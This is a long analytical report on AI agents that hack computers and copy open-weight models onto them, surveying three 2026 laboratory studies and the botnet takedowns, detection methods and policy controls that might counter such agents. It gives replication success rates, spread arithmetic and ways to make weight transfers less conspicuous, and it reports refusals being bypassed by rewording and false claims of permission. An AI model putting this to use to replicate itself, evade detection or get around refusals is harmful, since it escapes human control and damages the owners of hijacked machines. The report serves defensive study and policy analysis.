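An open-weight model that fits on one graphics card can run on anyone's card, so an agent that broke into other people's computers and installed the model there would need neither a provider nor hardware of its own. In 2026, three research groups tested how close current models are to doing this, using machines they had set up for the purpose. Two groups got the whole cycle of break-in and installation to work on networks that included powerful processors. The third used much cheaper devices and got only parts of the cycle to work.

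### Carrying the weights or stealing the access

Anthropic's researchers distinguish two kinds of self-copying agent. A weight-based replicator copies the model's weights to the machines it infects and runs the model there. An API-based replicator has no model of its own. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, it would steal people's credentials for commercial AI services and use the provider's hosted model.

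An agent that reaches a hosted model through an API has much less to copy than one that carries its own model. *personality self replicators*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that weight files are very large, which makes them hard for current models to copy, and that some companies have begun to guard against such copying. Copying an OpenClaw agent takes the program, a working API key and the folder of text files that holds the agent's personality and memory.

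But the provider can cancel the key, and each new copy adds to the bill. Suppose copies of the example agent from the cost section, which each cost $14.40 a day to run on Claude Opus 5.5, share one stolen key and double in number every day. Leaving rate limits aside, they would reach a $500 monthly cap on the sixth day, with 32 copies running. They would reach a $200,000 cap on day 14, with 8,192 copies, and would then need another key.

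A weight-based replicator never gets such a bill, because the owners of the infected machines pay for the electricity. However, it can run only on machines with enough memory for its model, and most computers on the internet don't have enough for a good one.

### From one GPU server to the next

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of weight-based replication on servers with data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The researchers work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server, then copy a model and its program onto it. The server ran a website with one deliberate flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests.

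The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Parameters | Gained administrator control | Produced a working copy | Success rate once in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 58% | 33% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not public | 100% | 16% | 16% |
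| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not public | 97% | 81% | 83% |

Breaking into the server was easier than copying the model and getting the copy to work. Opus 4.5 took control of the server every time but still failed in five runs out of six, mostly because the copied model started but did not answer. Qwen3.5-122B often failed earlier. In half the runs where it had control, it never launched the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most of the open-weight models' failures after gaining control to histories that grew too long and transfers that timed out.

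No step strictly needed a large model, because Qwen3.6-27B completed all of them on a single GPU. But only Opus 4.6 finished reliably. Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size, but each had fewer than 50 counted runs, so the difference could be chance. The two models also worked inside different agent programs.

Counting the runs in which a model refused lowers these success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 percent of all runs. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33 percent to 15 percent when refusals are counted. But refusals by an open-weight model are a weak protection, because they were inconsistent, different wording could avoid them, and anyone with the weights can train them away.

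The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves, since they had no access to their own weights. Anthropic could have stopped Opus 4.6 partway through such a run, but it could not have stopped a Qwen copy that was already working.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. In a single chain that they started on a server in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. In repeated tests with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 9 percent at the second machine and 6 percent at the third.

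Such low rates would not necessarily stop a replicator, because a copy that fails can try somewhere else. If each copy attacks k suitable machines and succeeds with probability p at each, the number of copies grows when

k × p > 1

Each copy needs a little over three suitable machines at a success rate of 33 percent, and about 17 at 6 percent. How far the agent can spread depends mainly on how many machines are suitable. The experiment provides little evidence about that number, because the researchers gave the agent its target's address. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have large GPUs, are reachable, and are easy to break into.

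Their targets were also easier than real ones, because they had no defensive software and stored login details where few real websites would keep them. Air and colleagues suggest that the smaller models would also fit on a home graphics card, citing Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters. That limit assumes compressed weights and a short history, whereas the GPUs in the experiment had 80 GB of memory. Replication between home computers is therefore plausible, but this study did not show it.

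### Machines that borrow a model from an infected neighbour

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment led from the University of Toronto. The team built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, all with weaknesses common in real companies. The worm used one open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, and nobody intervened during a run.

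| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 | Not a count of machines |
| Machines on which it gained elevated access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the middle result as 73.8 percent "of the network", but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70 percent, which does not affect the conclusion. The number of copies also varied between runs, with a spread of about three either side of the average. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations.

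These results are strong for a small model, and much of the success is due to the program around it. Guan and colleagues argue that small models fail at hacking more from lack of knowledge than from poor reasoning. Their program splits an attack into phases, records what the agent has discovered and supplies technical information when the model needs it. Given public security advisories, the worm exploited three flaws that became known only after the model's training had ended. A worm of this kind could therefore attack newly announced flaws before many organisations have installed the fixes. However, skilled people had to build the program first, and the experiment did not test whether a model could have built it alone.

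A security camera or an office computer usually can't run the model. When the worm infected such a machine, the copy there sent its requests to an infected machine with a GPU, which ran the model and returned the next action. When the worm took over another machine with a GPU, it installed the model there too. The infected GPU machines served the others as a provider serves its customers, except that nobody checked accounts, counted tokens or screened requests.

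Guan and colleagues conclude that a provider's safety controls, such as refusals and rate limits, are "structurally irrelevant" to the worm. They are right about the provider, since no company receives the requests and could refuse them, and there is no key to cancel. But the worm still had choke points, as the first section defines them, because the machines without GPUs could do nothing once they lost contact with every machine that ran the model. The researchers note that removing any single machine would not halt the worm, since the model runs in several places. This is true only after the worm has infected a second GPU machine, which could take a while in an office with few GPUs. Until then, the whole worm depends on one computer.

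The network was vulnerable by design. The paper is a preprint and was still under peer review. The team has withheld parts of the method and limits access to the code, which is sensible but makes the results hard for others to check. The team is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access.

### Television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published on October 12, describes Anthropic's tests of how far replication could get on much cheaper hardware, using models that could run on household devices. Such devices are numerous and often badly protected. Kimwolf, a botnet (a large group of hijacked machines under one controller), had already infected more than two million of them, mostly off-brand Android television boxes, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon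 copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobby computers and Macs to data-centre processors. Ordinary malware works only on the systems its author prepared it for, so this ability to adapt is the main advantage a model would give a worm.

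In another test, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and the example agent's daily output of 144 such answers would take more than four days.

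*Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Anthropic's estimates that, running on such boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. Anthropic calculated these times from the measured speed and the number of tokens needed for set-up.

In a further test, the researchers put an agent on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told it to spread to the rest, which it could enter through an open port that required no password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, the true rate of reaching all eight could be anywhere from about 40 to 95 percent. No other open-weight model managed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

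In this test, GLM-5.2 was far too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device instead of copying itself. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, because the small models could not have continued it. The network therefore depended on a central server, which a weight-based replicator is supposed to do without.

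| Experiment | Model that did the work | Model it installed | What the researchers made easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers, May 2026 | Qwen, Claude or GPT | Qwen | Gave the target's address and left one simple flaw |
| Mixed network, June 2026 | An open-weight model on one GPU | The same model, on machines with a GPU | Made all 33 machines vulnerable |
| Imitation Android devices, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Left a port open without a password |

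### What the critics dispute

Outside experts quickly objected to Anthropic's conclusions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the machines required no login. In his view, the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the same objections and adds that the experiment used a controlling model that ran elsewhere.

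The separate server is the most serious of these problems. Anthropic has shown that a large model can manage the spread and that small models can set themselves up, but not that one model can do both on a cheap device. The open port matters less for television boxes, because real ones are often nearly as easy to enter, as Kimwolf's two million victims suggest. It would matter a great deal for a company's servers.

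Kurtzer's complaint also applies more to the headlines than to the report, in which Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified and write that small models still make mistakes when they combine the steps. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones and Kurtzer's business is open-source software.

In all three experiments, researchers told the agents to spread, which limits what the results show. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the models in the May study did not decide to reproduce. The researchers told them to, gave them the tools and pointed them at weak systems. The results are therefore most relevant to criminals and spies, who would give the same instruction. There is less evidence about whether agents might copy themselves unasked.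 Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models' scores on self-replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Another objection, from Tom's Hardware, is that a replicator on television boxes would not be worth building. A fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but Anthropic estimates that together they would produce about as much output as 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take agents a combined total of about 6,300 years, even at 28 hours per device.

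That last figure is misleading, because infected machines would work at the same time. Going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. If each group of machines took 71 to 150 hours to set up another, the whole process would take 50 to 106 days. The real time would be longer, since this assumes that every attempt succeeds, new targets are always available and nobody cleans an infected machine, but months is still a more realistic estimate than millennia.

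The comparison with 40 GPUs is harder to answer. Someone who wanted computing power could get more by breaking into one small data centre. A more practical design would probably use ordinary code for routine work and call a model only when something unexpected happened, as Tom's Hardware suggests. It could also borrow from the Toronto worm and let a few infected gaming computers run the model for thousands of weaker devices. Neither group has tested that combination on real household hardware.

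### What defenders could notice

Weight-based and API-based replicators leave their traces in different places.

| | Weight-based | API-based |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a new machine | Several gigabytes or more | A program and some text files |
| Where the computing happens | On infected machines, which become busier | On the provider's servers |
| What gives it away | Large transfers, unfamiliar model software, scanning of the network | Unusual use of a key, unexpected charges, scanning of the network |
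| Who is best placed to notice | The machine's owner or an internet provider | The model provider or the key's owner |

The transfer of the weights is the clearest sign of a weight-based replicator. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate. A television box downloads gigabytes of video anyway, so an incoming model might not stand out, but a box that sends gigabytes to other people's homes probably would. When a model is split among several boxes, the boxes also have to exchange data for as long as the model runs.

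The same signs are much less unusual in data centres. The largest Qwen model in the May study is 119 GB, and companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size and start new model servers. The agents also moved the files in several ways and arranged each copy differently, so a defender could not rely on a fixed pattern. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the infected host. This avoids the suspicious transfer between the two machines but adds a download that a hosting company can see.

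Each replication in that study took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intruder. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since ordinary intruders try to avoid notice and do not move 119 GB across the network. But even a company that noticed within a day could find many copies.

An attacker can make a worm less conspicuous by sending its model more slowly, and the relative delay is smallest for worms that are already slow. Sending a 14 GB model at one megabit per second would take 31 hours. This would greatly slow a worm that spreads between GPU servers, where copying otherwise takes under an hour. On television boxes, where set-up already takes at least 71 hours, it would add less than half to that time.

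None of the experiments measured how often defenders would catch a replicator that tried to hide. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to conceal its activity, so criminals might build one that is harder to find.

### Testing the forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman make their forecast in two steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, those with up to 30 billion parameters will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Small weight-based replicators may become possible soon after. Some news reports merged the two steps. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, applied the end-of-year date to small models replicating autonomously.

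The forecast for general ability is plausible but optimistic about small models. If GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a small model that matched it in December 2026 would be a year behind the hosted models. That lag is at the upper end of Epoch AI's range for models that run on home graphics cards, but Osman expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 about a year later than Anthropic does. Epoch AI's range dates from August 2025, so it doesn't show whether small models are on schedule.

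General ability is also an uncertain predictor of replication. Anthropic based the forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. In the May study, the success rate rose from 16 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released three months later. Apparently, a modest gain in general ability can greatly improve success on a task with many steps. A small model might therefore become able to replicate before its index score catches up, or match the score and still fail at the last step.

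Other evidence suggests that small models need less improvement than the forecast assumes, at least on good hardware. Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself between GPU servers in May, and the Toronto worm spread through most of a network in June with a model that fits on one GPU. The tasks were different, however. If a model succeeds at one copy in three and can't retry, its chance of making seven copies in a row is 1 in 2,187, while GLM-5.2 made about that many in four of five trials. Anthropic's small models also became more reliable when they left notes for later copies. Their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones, according to Nolan.

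The second step of the forecast has weaker support. A model as capable as GLM-5.2, but with Gemma's size and design, would still produce 0.39 tokens per second on 15 television boxes. Better models may finish the set-up with fewer tokens, and newer devices have faster chips, but Anthropic's projection from index scores doesn't account for either. Copying between GPU machines has already worked in the laboratory, but doing so between cheap household devices needs progress in both models and hardware. "Soon after" the end of 2026 therefore looks too early for household devices.

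### No confirmed case outside a laboratory

Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The company also stressed that its own tests had not shown one spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

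Each of the real cases from 2025 and 2026 lacks at least one essential part. The LAMEHUG malware ran on victims' computers but got its commands from a model hosted by Hugging Face. CopyCop very likely ran its own models, on servers that its backers paid for, and did not copy itself to other people's machines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, but their model stayed on OpenAI's servers.

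The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence against a large, fast-growing replicator, which would have to move many large files. It is much weaker evidence against a small one, because no provider would have a record of its requests, and the owner of an infected TV box may notice only that the box has become slow.

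## Shutting down a network that has no provider

Agents that run their own model on hijacked machines have no account for a provider to close. To the police they would look much like a botnet, which police forces have years of experience with. The takedowns of Emotet and GameOver Zeus are well documented and useful for comparison because the two botnets distributed orders differently. Emotet's operators used central servers, while the computers in GameOver Zeus passed orders to one another.

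### How the police took over Emotet

Emotet spread through emails with infected Word documents, and its operators rented out access to victims' computers to other criminals. The operators used several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators spent nearly two years mapping those servers, according to WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). Agencies from eight countries then took control of them in late January 2021.

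Computers infected with Emotet downloaded updates from its servers, so the police replaced the malware on those servers with a file of their own. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file stopped the criminals from communicating with any computer that downloaded it. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. Foreign police changed files only on servers in their own countries. The FBI described the operation in an affidavit for a US search warrant.

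The police file did not remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet. On April 25, police used the same servers to send out a module that uninstalled Emotet itself. SecurityWeek (2021) credits the Dutch police with cleaning roughly one million computers, while HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) credits the German police with the cleanup.

Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Its operators used TrickBot, a separate botnet that Emotet had once helped spread, to install Emotet on computers TrickBot already controlled, so they did not need any of the cleaned machines.

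### GameOver Zeus and its peer-to-peer design

GameOver Zeus appeared in 2011 and stole banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that it infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. Infected computers fetched commands and sent back stolen passwords through other infected computers, which made the network harder to disconnect.

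Even so, the network had command servers behind its peers. Ukrainian authorities seized and copied servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on May 7, 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News. The main operation began on May 30. It followed months of technical and legal work, according to *GameOver* (2014) by CrowdStrike, which took part. A federal court in Pittsburgh had authorised the US government to redirect the infected computers' requests to substitute servers. The order also let the FBI collect the computers' internet addresses so that others could help the owners remove the malware.

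By July, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server, but the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Based on the original estimate, between 345,000 and 690,000 computers still had the malware, though the criminals could no longer use it.

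The criminals began again on July 10 with a new wave of infected emails (Krebs on Security, 2014). Sophos' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* found that the new version had replaced the peer-to-peer design with central servers. The authorities still controlled the old network, so the criminals had to start infecting computers from scratch.

### SocGholish and the pattern of return

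SocGholish has spread malware since 2017 by hacking ordinary websites and showing their visitors fake browser updates. In June 2026 an international police coalition took down 106 of its servers and domains, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026). Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) dates the action to the week of June 15 to 19.

Dutch police also removed malware and backdoors from 14,971 websites, including those of restaurants and garages. But Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* reports leaked login details for 1.4 million WordPress sites, about 94 times as many, which leaves those sites open to infection. The security company Infoblox told Help Net Security that the main question was whether and how quickly the operators would rebuild.

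| | Emotet, 2021 | GameOver Zeus, 2014 | SocGholish, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it worked | Central servers | Peer-to-peer, with command servers behind | Servers and domains behind hacked websites |
| Preparation | Nearly two years | Months | Not published |
| Known size | About 1.6 million computers | 500,000 to one million computers | 14,971 websites cleaned |
| Infections left | Few, after the April uninstall | About 69 percent after six weeks, but cut off from the criminals | Not published |
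| Return | After almost ten months | A new version after about six weeks | Unclear in June 2026 |

Other criminal services have come back after similar operations. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Bumblebee reappeared within five months, SystemBC within three and DanaBot within six. He still thinks the takedowns are worthwhile because they force criminals to spend time rebuilding and make them more suspicious of one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn, which assumes that the network recovers slowly enough for the police to return in time.

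### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The botnet precedent fits best when agents share a model. In the Toronto worm experiment, infected machines without a powerful processor sent their model requests to an infected machine that had one, much as GameOver Zeus computers got commands from their peers. Investigators could perhaps set up a substitute model server that sent every machine an instruction to do nothing. The worm's author could guard against this by making the real servers sign their replies, but investigators who seized one of those servers would probably find its signing key. Nobody appears to have tested this against a worm that runs on a language model.

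Botnet takedowns are a much weaker precedent when each machine runs its own model. A GameOver Zeus computer that lost contact with the criminals could still steal passwords but could not deliver them. An agent with a local model can keep choosing actions after it loses contact with its operator, and may find another way to send its results. Police could reach every active Emotet machine through the botnet's update system, but a replicator does not need such a system.

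Cleaning machines one by one is also too slow against something that spreads by itself. A 31 percent fall in six weeks means owners and internet providers cleaned about 0.9 percent of the remaining computers each day. By this reference's calculation, a network cleaned at that rate would still grow if each infected machine infected another in less than 113 days. In the laboratory, copying a model between GPU servers took less than an hour. Owners might clean their machines faster if the malware were still doing damage, but they would have to be many times faster to stop the spread.

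Finally, police can't treat every computer in an agent network as a victim's. CopyCop's operator very likely used servers that Russian military intelligence had paid for, so there was no unsuspecting owner to warn. Police would have to find the operator and seize the hardware, which is difficult across borders. The United States charged a man from Anapa, Russia, with running GameOver Zeus, but took over the network without waiting for his arrest.

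### Owners, internet companies and banks

The owners of hijacked machines can remove an agent completely, but only if they know it is there. Some governments now remove malware for them. Uren reports that in June 2026 Canada's intelligence service obtained a court warrant to remove a botnet's malware from Canadian servers, home routers and smart devices. Such a warrant would also help remove local models from hijacked machines, though agents that install themselves differently on each machine would be harder to remove from many machines at once.

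Patching prevents new infections, but maintainers are falling behind. The Stimson Center notes that finding flaws faster does not fix them, and that current patching systems often can't handle the reports they already receive. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Linux developers disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, and that AI tools probably found them. Manufacturers can do more for devices whose owners never update them. After researchers found that 42 percent of the apps in LG's television store secretly routed strangers' internet traffic through people's sets, LG promised to remove those apps.

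Internet providers helped clean computers infected with GameOver Zeus, and hosting companies can disconnect servers. During the Emotet operation, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers about compromised addresses and alerted authorities in over 50 countries. But running an agent's model on one machine produces no internet traffic. An internet provider sees only what the agent sends and receives through its tools, which may look like ordinary browsing. A transfer of the model's weights to a new machine is easier to spot, but the copy may be complete before a provider notices.

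Payment services can stop criminals from spending what their agents earn, which can make fraud less profitable. The operation against SocGholish, Amadey and StealC restricted the use of cryptocurrency worth over €41 million. But banks can't cut off a local model by blocking payments for tokens, because its operator doesn't buy any. Payment controls also do little against a network that a government funds or that somebody runs for fun.

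### Websites that refuse agents

A website can block an agent no matter where the agent's model runs, so this control looks promising for networks without a provider. The Verge reported in October 2026 that several large companies were restricting AI agents, as summarised in UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*. Yelp admits agents only under a paid licence, Delta doesn't let them book flights, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons.

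Some sites block agents by accident. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes how Walmart's checks that visitors are human stopped Meta's shopping assistant, even though the two companies are partners. The law is unsettled. Amazon won an order that stopped Perplexity's agent from shopping on its site, but an appeals court overturned the order in August, and the case continues.

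Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, has made it easier for them to refuse agents. Since September 15, new sites that use its service block agents by default on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare also now requires operators of recognised bots to show that they identify themselves honestly, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026).

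A harmful agent has no reason to identify itself. Many sites state their rules for bots in a file called robots.txt, which a bot can ignore. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* cites a finding that 30 percent of visits by AI bots in late 2025 broke such rules. Publishers still value blocking because it makes bot operators pay for household internet connections to disguise their bots. Agents on hijacked home computers would avoid this cost because they already have household connections.

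Refusal works better where a site checks the customer's identity as well as whether the visitor is a program. A bank can require a second proof of identity before it transfers money, whether a person or a program requests it. This protects the account even if the bank can't detect agents and their developers don't cooperate.

### Removing weights from the sites that distribute them

Companies such as Hugging Face can delete a model's files from their sites. This would stop some replicators, since agents in Palisade's experiment sometimes downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the infected machine. It would also stop people who had not downloaded the model and did not know where else to find it.

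However, deletion does not affect existing copies, and anyone with a copy can share it. *The Closing Window* gives the size of the leading open models as about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Models that run on home graphics cards are much smaller. A distributor therefore has the most influence before a model becomes popular, when it is also hardest to know whether anyone will misuse it.

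### Controls before release

The June 2 executive order created a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center. For a hosted model, screening can lead to better safeguards, and the provider can add more later. For an open-weight model, the testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that removing them is quick and easy. The testers would also have to anticipate better agent programs, because much of the ability of the Toronto team's worm came from the program the team built around a small model.

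In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their largest customers, much as banks do. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than limiting chip sales, because a company can control how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

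The scheme is meant for the development of frontier models, so it would apply only above a set amount of computing power. That spares small customers the checks, but it would also miss most of the networks discussed here. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself between servers with a single GPU each, and anyone renting one GPU would probably fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these networks but would require checking huge numbers of harmless customers. At any threshold, the checks would not cover hijacked machines or hardware that the operator owns.

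Controls built into chips could reach hardware that people own rather than rent. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to work, using a mechanism owners cannot switch off. It also recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to use the cloud instead. These measures would not affect chips already sold, and applying them to gaming cards would affect millions of people to stop a few. Having to rent chips would also prevent an organisation from doing what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, which was to keep a model that nobody else could switch off.

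Governments are also considering limits on Chinese models. In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for Chinese AI companies, after officials accused Moonshot of copying American models' abilities through distillation. The Entity List restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign firm, but a listing would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the firm's weights. Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on Chinese models at the same time. Uren thinks the Chinese government will not tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. Chinese export limits would reduce the supply of new models more effectively than an American ban, but GLM-5.2 and its predecessors would remain available.

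### The argument of *The Closing Window*

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges governments to prepare such controls before they know whether they will need them. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on only a few. Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models because controlling their use afterwards would be far harder.

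Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training runs above a computing-power threshold, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would also restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective and inspect one another for compliance. People could still run existing models, which he thinks are not catastrophically dangerous.

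The plan becomes harder to carry out as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 GPUs to train today and the trend continues, a single GPU could train an equally capable one in the same time after

ln(10,000) / ln(g)

years, where g is the yearly factor. This gives about 8.4 years at a factor of 3 and 2.2 years at a factor of 60. Barnett rates efficiency gains and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse. Even before release, a developer could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy of a model, because training itself leaves many copies on different chips.

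The weakest premise is that the United States and China would agree to such a plan and let each other verify it. Barnett recognises that without that agreement, a country that restrained its own developers would risk falling behind. He also accepts that leaders are unlikely to allow the inspections today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent supports inspections of large data centres. It is less helpful for inspecting research and model weights, which are much easier to conceal than a missile.

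Barnett also concedes that nobody can measure where the point of no return lies, and he takes this as a reason to act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether any particular measure is justified or already too late. He describes the burden of his recommendations as relatively small, which is easier to accept for tracking chip factories than for keeping small buyers from owning AI chips. His plan also lets people run existing models, so it would not stop the kinds of agents that CopyCop and the researchers' worms used.

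### What the law can reach

The European Union has the clearest power to act against a model itself. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, to restrict the model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

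Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act also covers developers outside Europe if they place their models on the European market, but are doubtful about enforcement. The Act divides responsibility between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay action against agents, and regulators need technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

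A recall order works for a hosted model because the provider can switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own download page and ask distributors to do the same, but it has no connection to the copies on other people's machines. Those copies don't check a key or fetch updates, so they can't be disabled through an update system as Emotet was. The Commission could fine the developer, but that might not stop any agents already using the model. Businesses in Europe might stop using a recalled model to avoid legal trouble, but criminals would keep using it.

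American law offers even less control over weights that are already public. The export order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. US export rules exempt most software that its developer has made public, and even if the rules applied, foreign users would already have copies. Authorities can still prosecute people for what they do with a model, but they must first find the person responsible, which is also the hardest part of most botnet cases.

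### The case for open release and the case for gating

Supporters of open release argue that restrictions mostly inconvenience people who obey them. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and the hacker got around each refusal by rewording his request and claiming to have permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should spend their effort on better security.

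The Stimson Center adds that open models are cheaper and easier to adapt to local languages and needs, and that many developers can look for faults in them. It expects countries to choose open Chinese models if the United States can withdraw its own at will. Competition matters to the Chinese developers too. Zixuan Li of Z.ai told the newsletter ChinaTalk that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". This commercial reason could disappear once the company has enough customers.

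The case for gating depends mainly on release being irreversible. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous model in public hands could also copy itself and resist shutdown, even extreme measures might fail to stop it. He cites a RAND report on disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and notes that some data centres are shielded against such pulses. These measures would themselves do enormous harm, which strengthens his case for preventing release.

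Each argument is sound for a different kind of model. Uren's hacker used abilities that are already widely available, and restricting the next release would not remove them. Barnett is concerned with models far more dangerous than today's, for which the harm from one mistaken release could outweigh the benefits of many useful ones. Current tests are poor at telling which kind a new model is before anyone publishes it.

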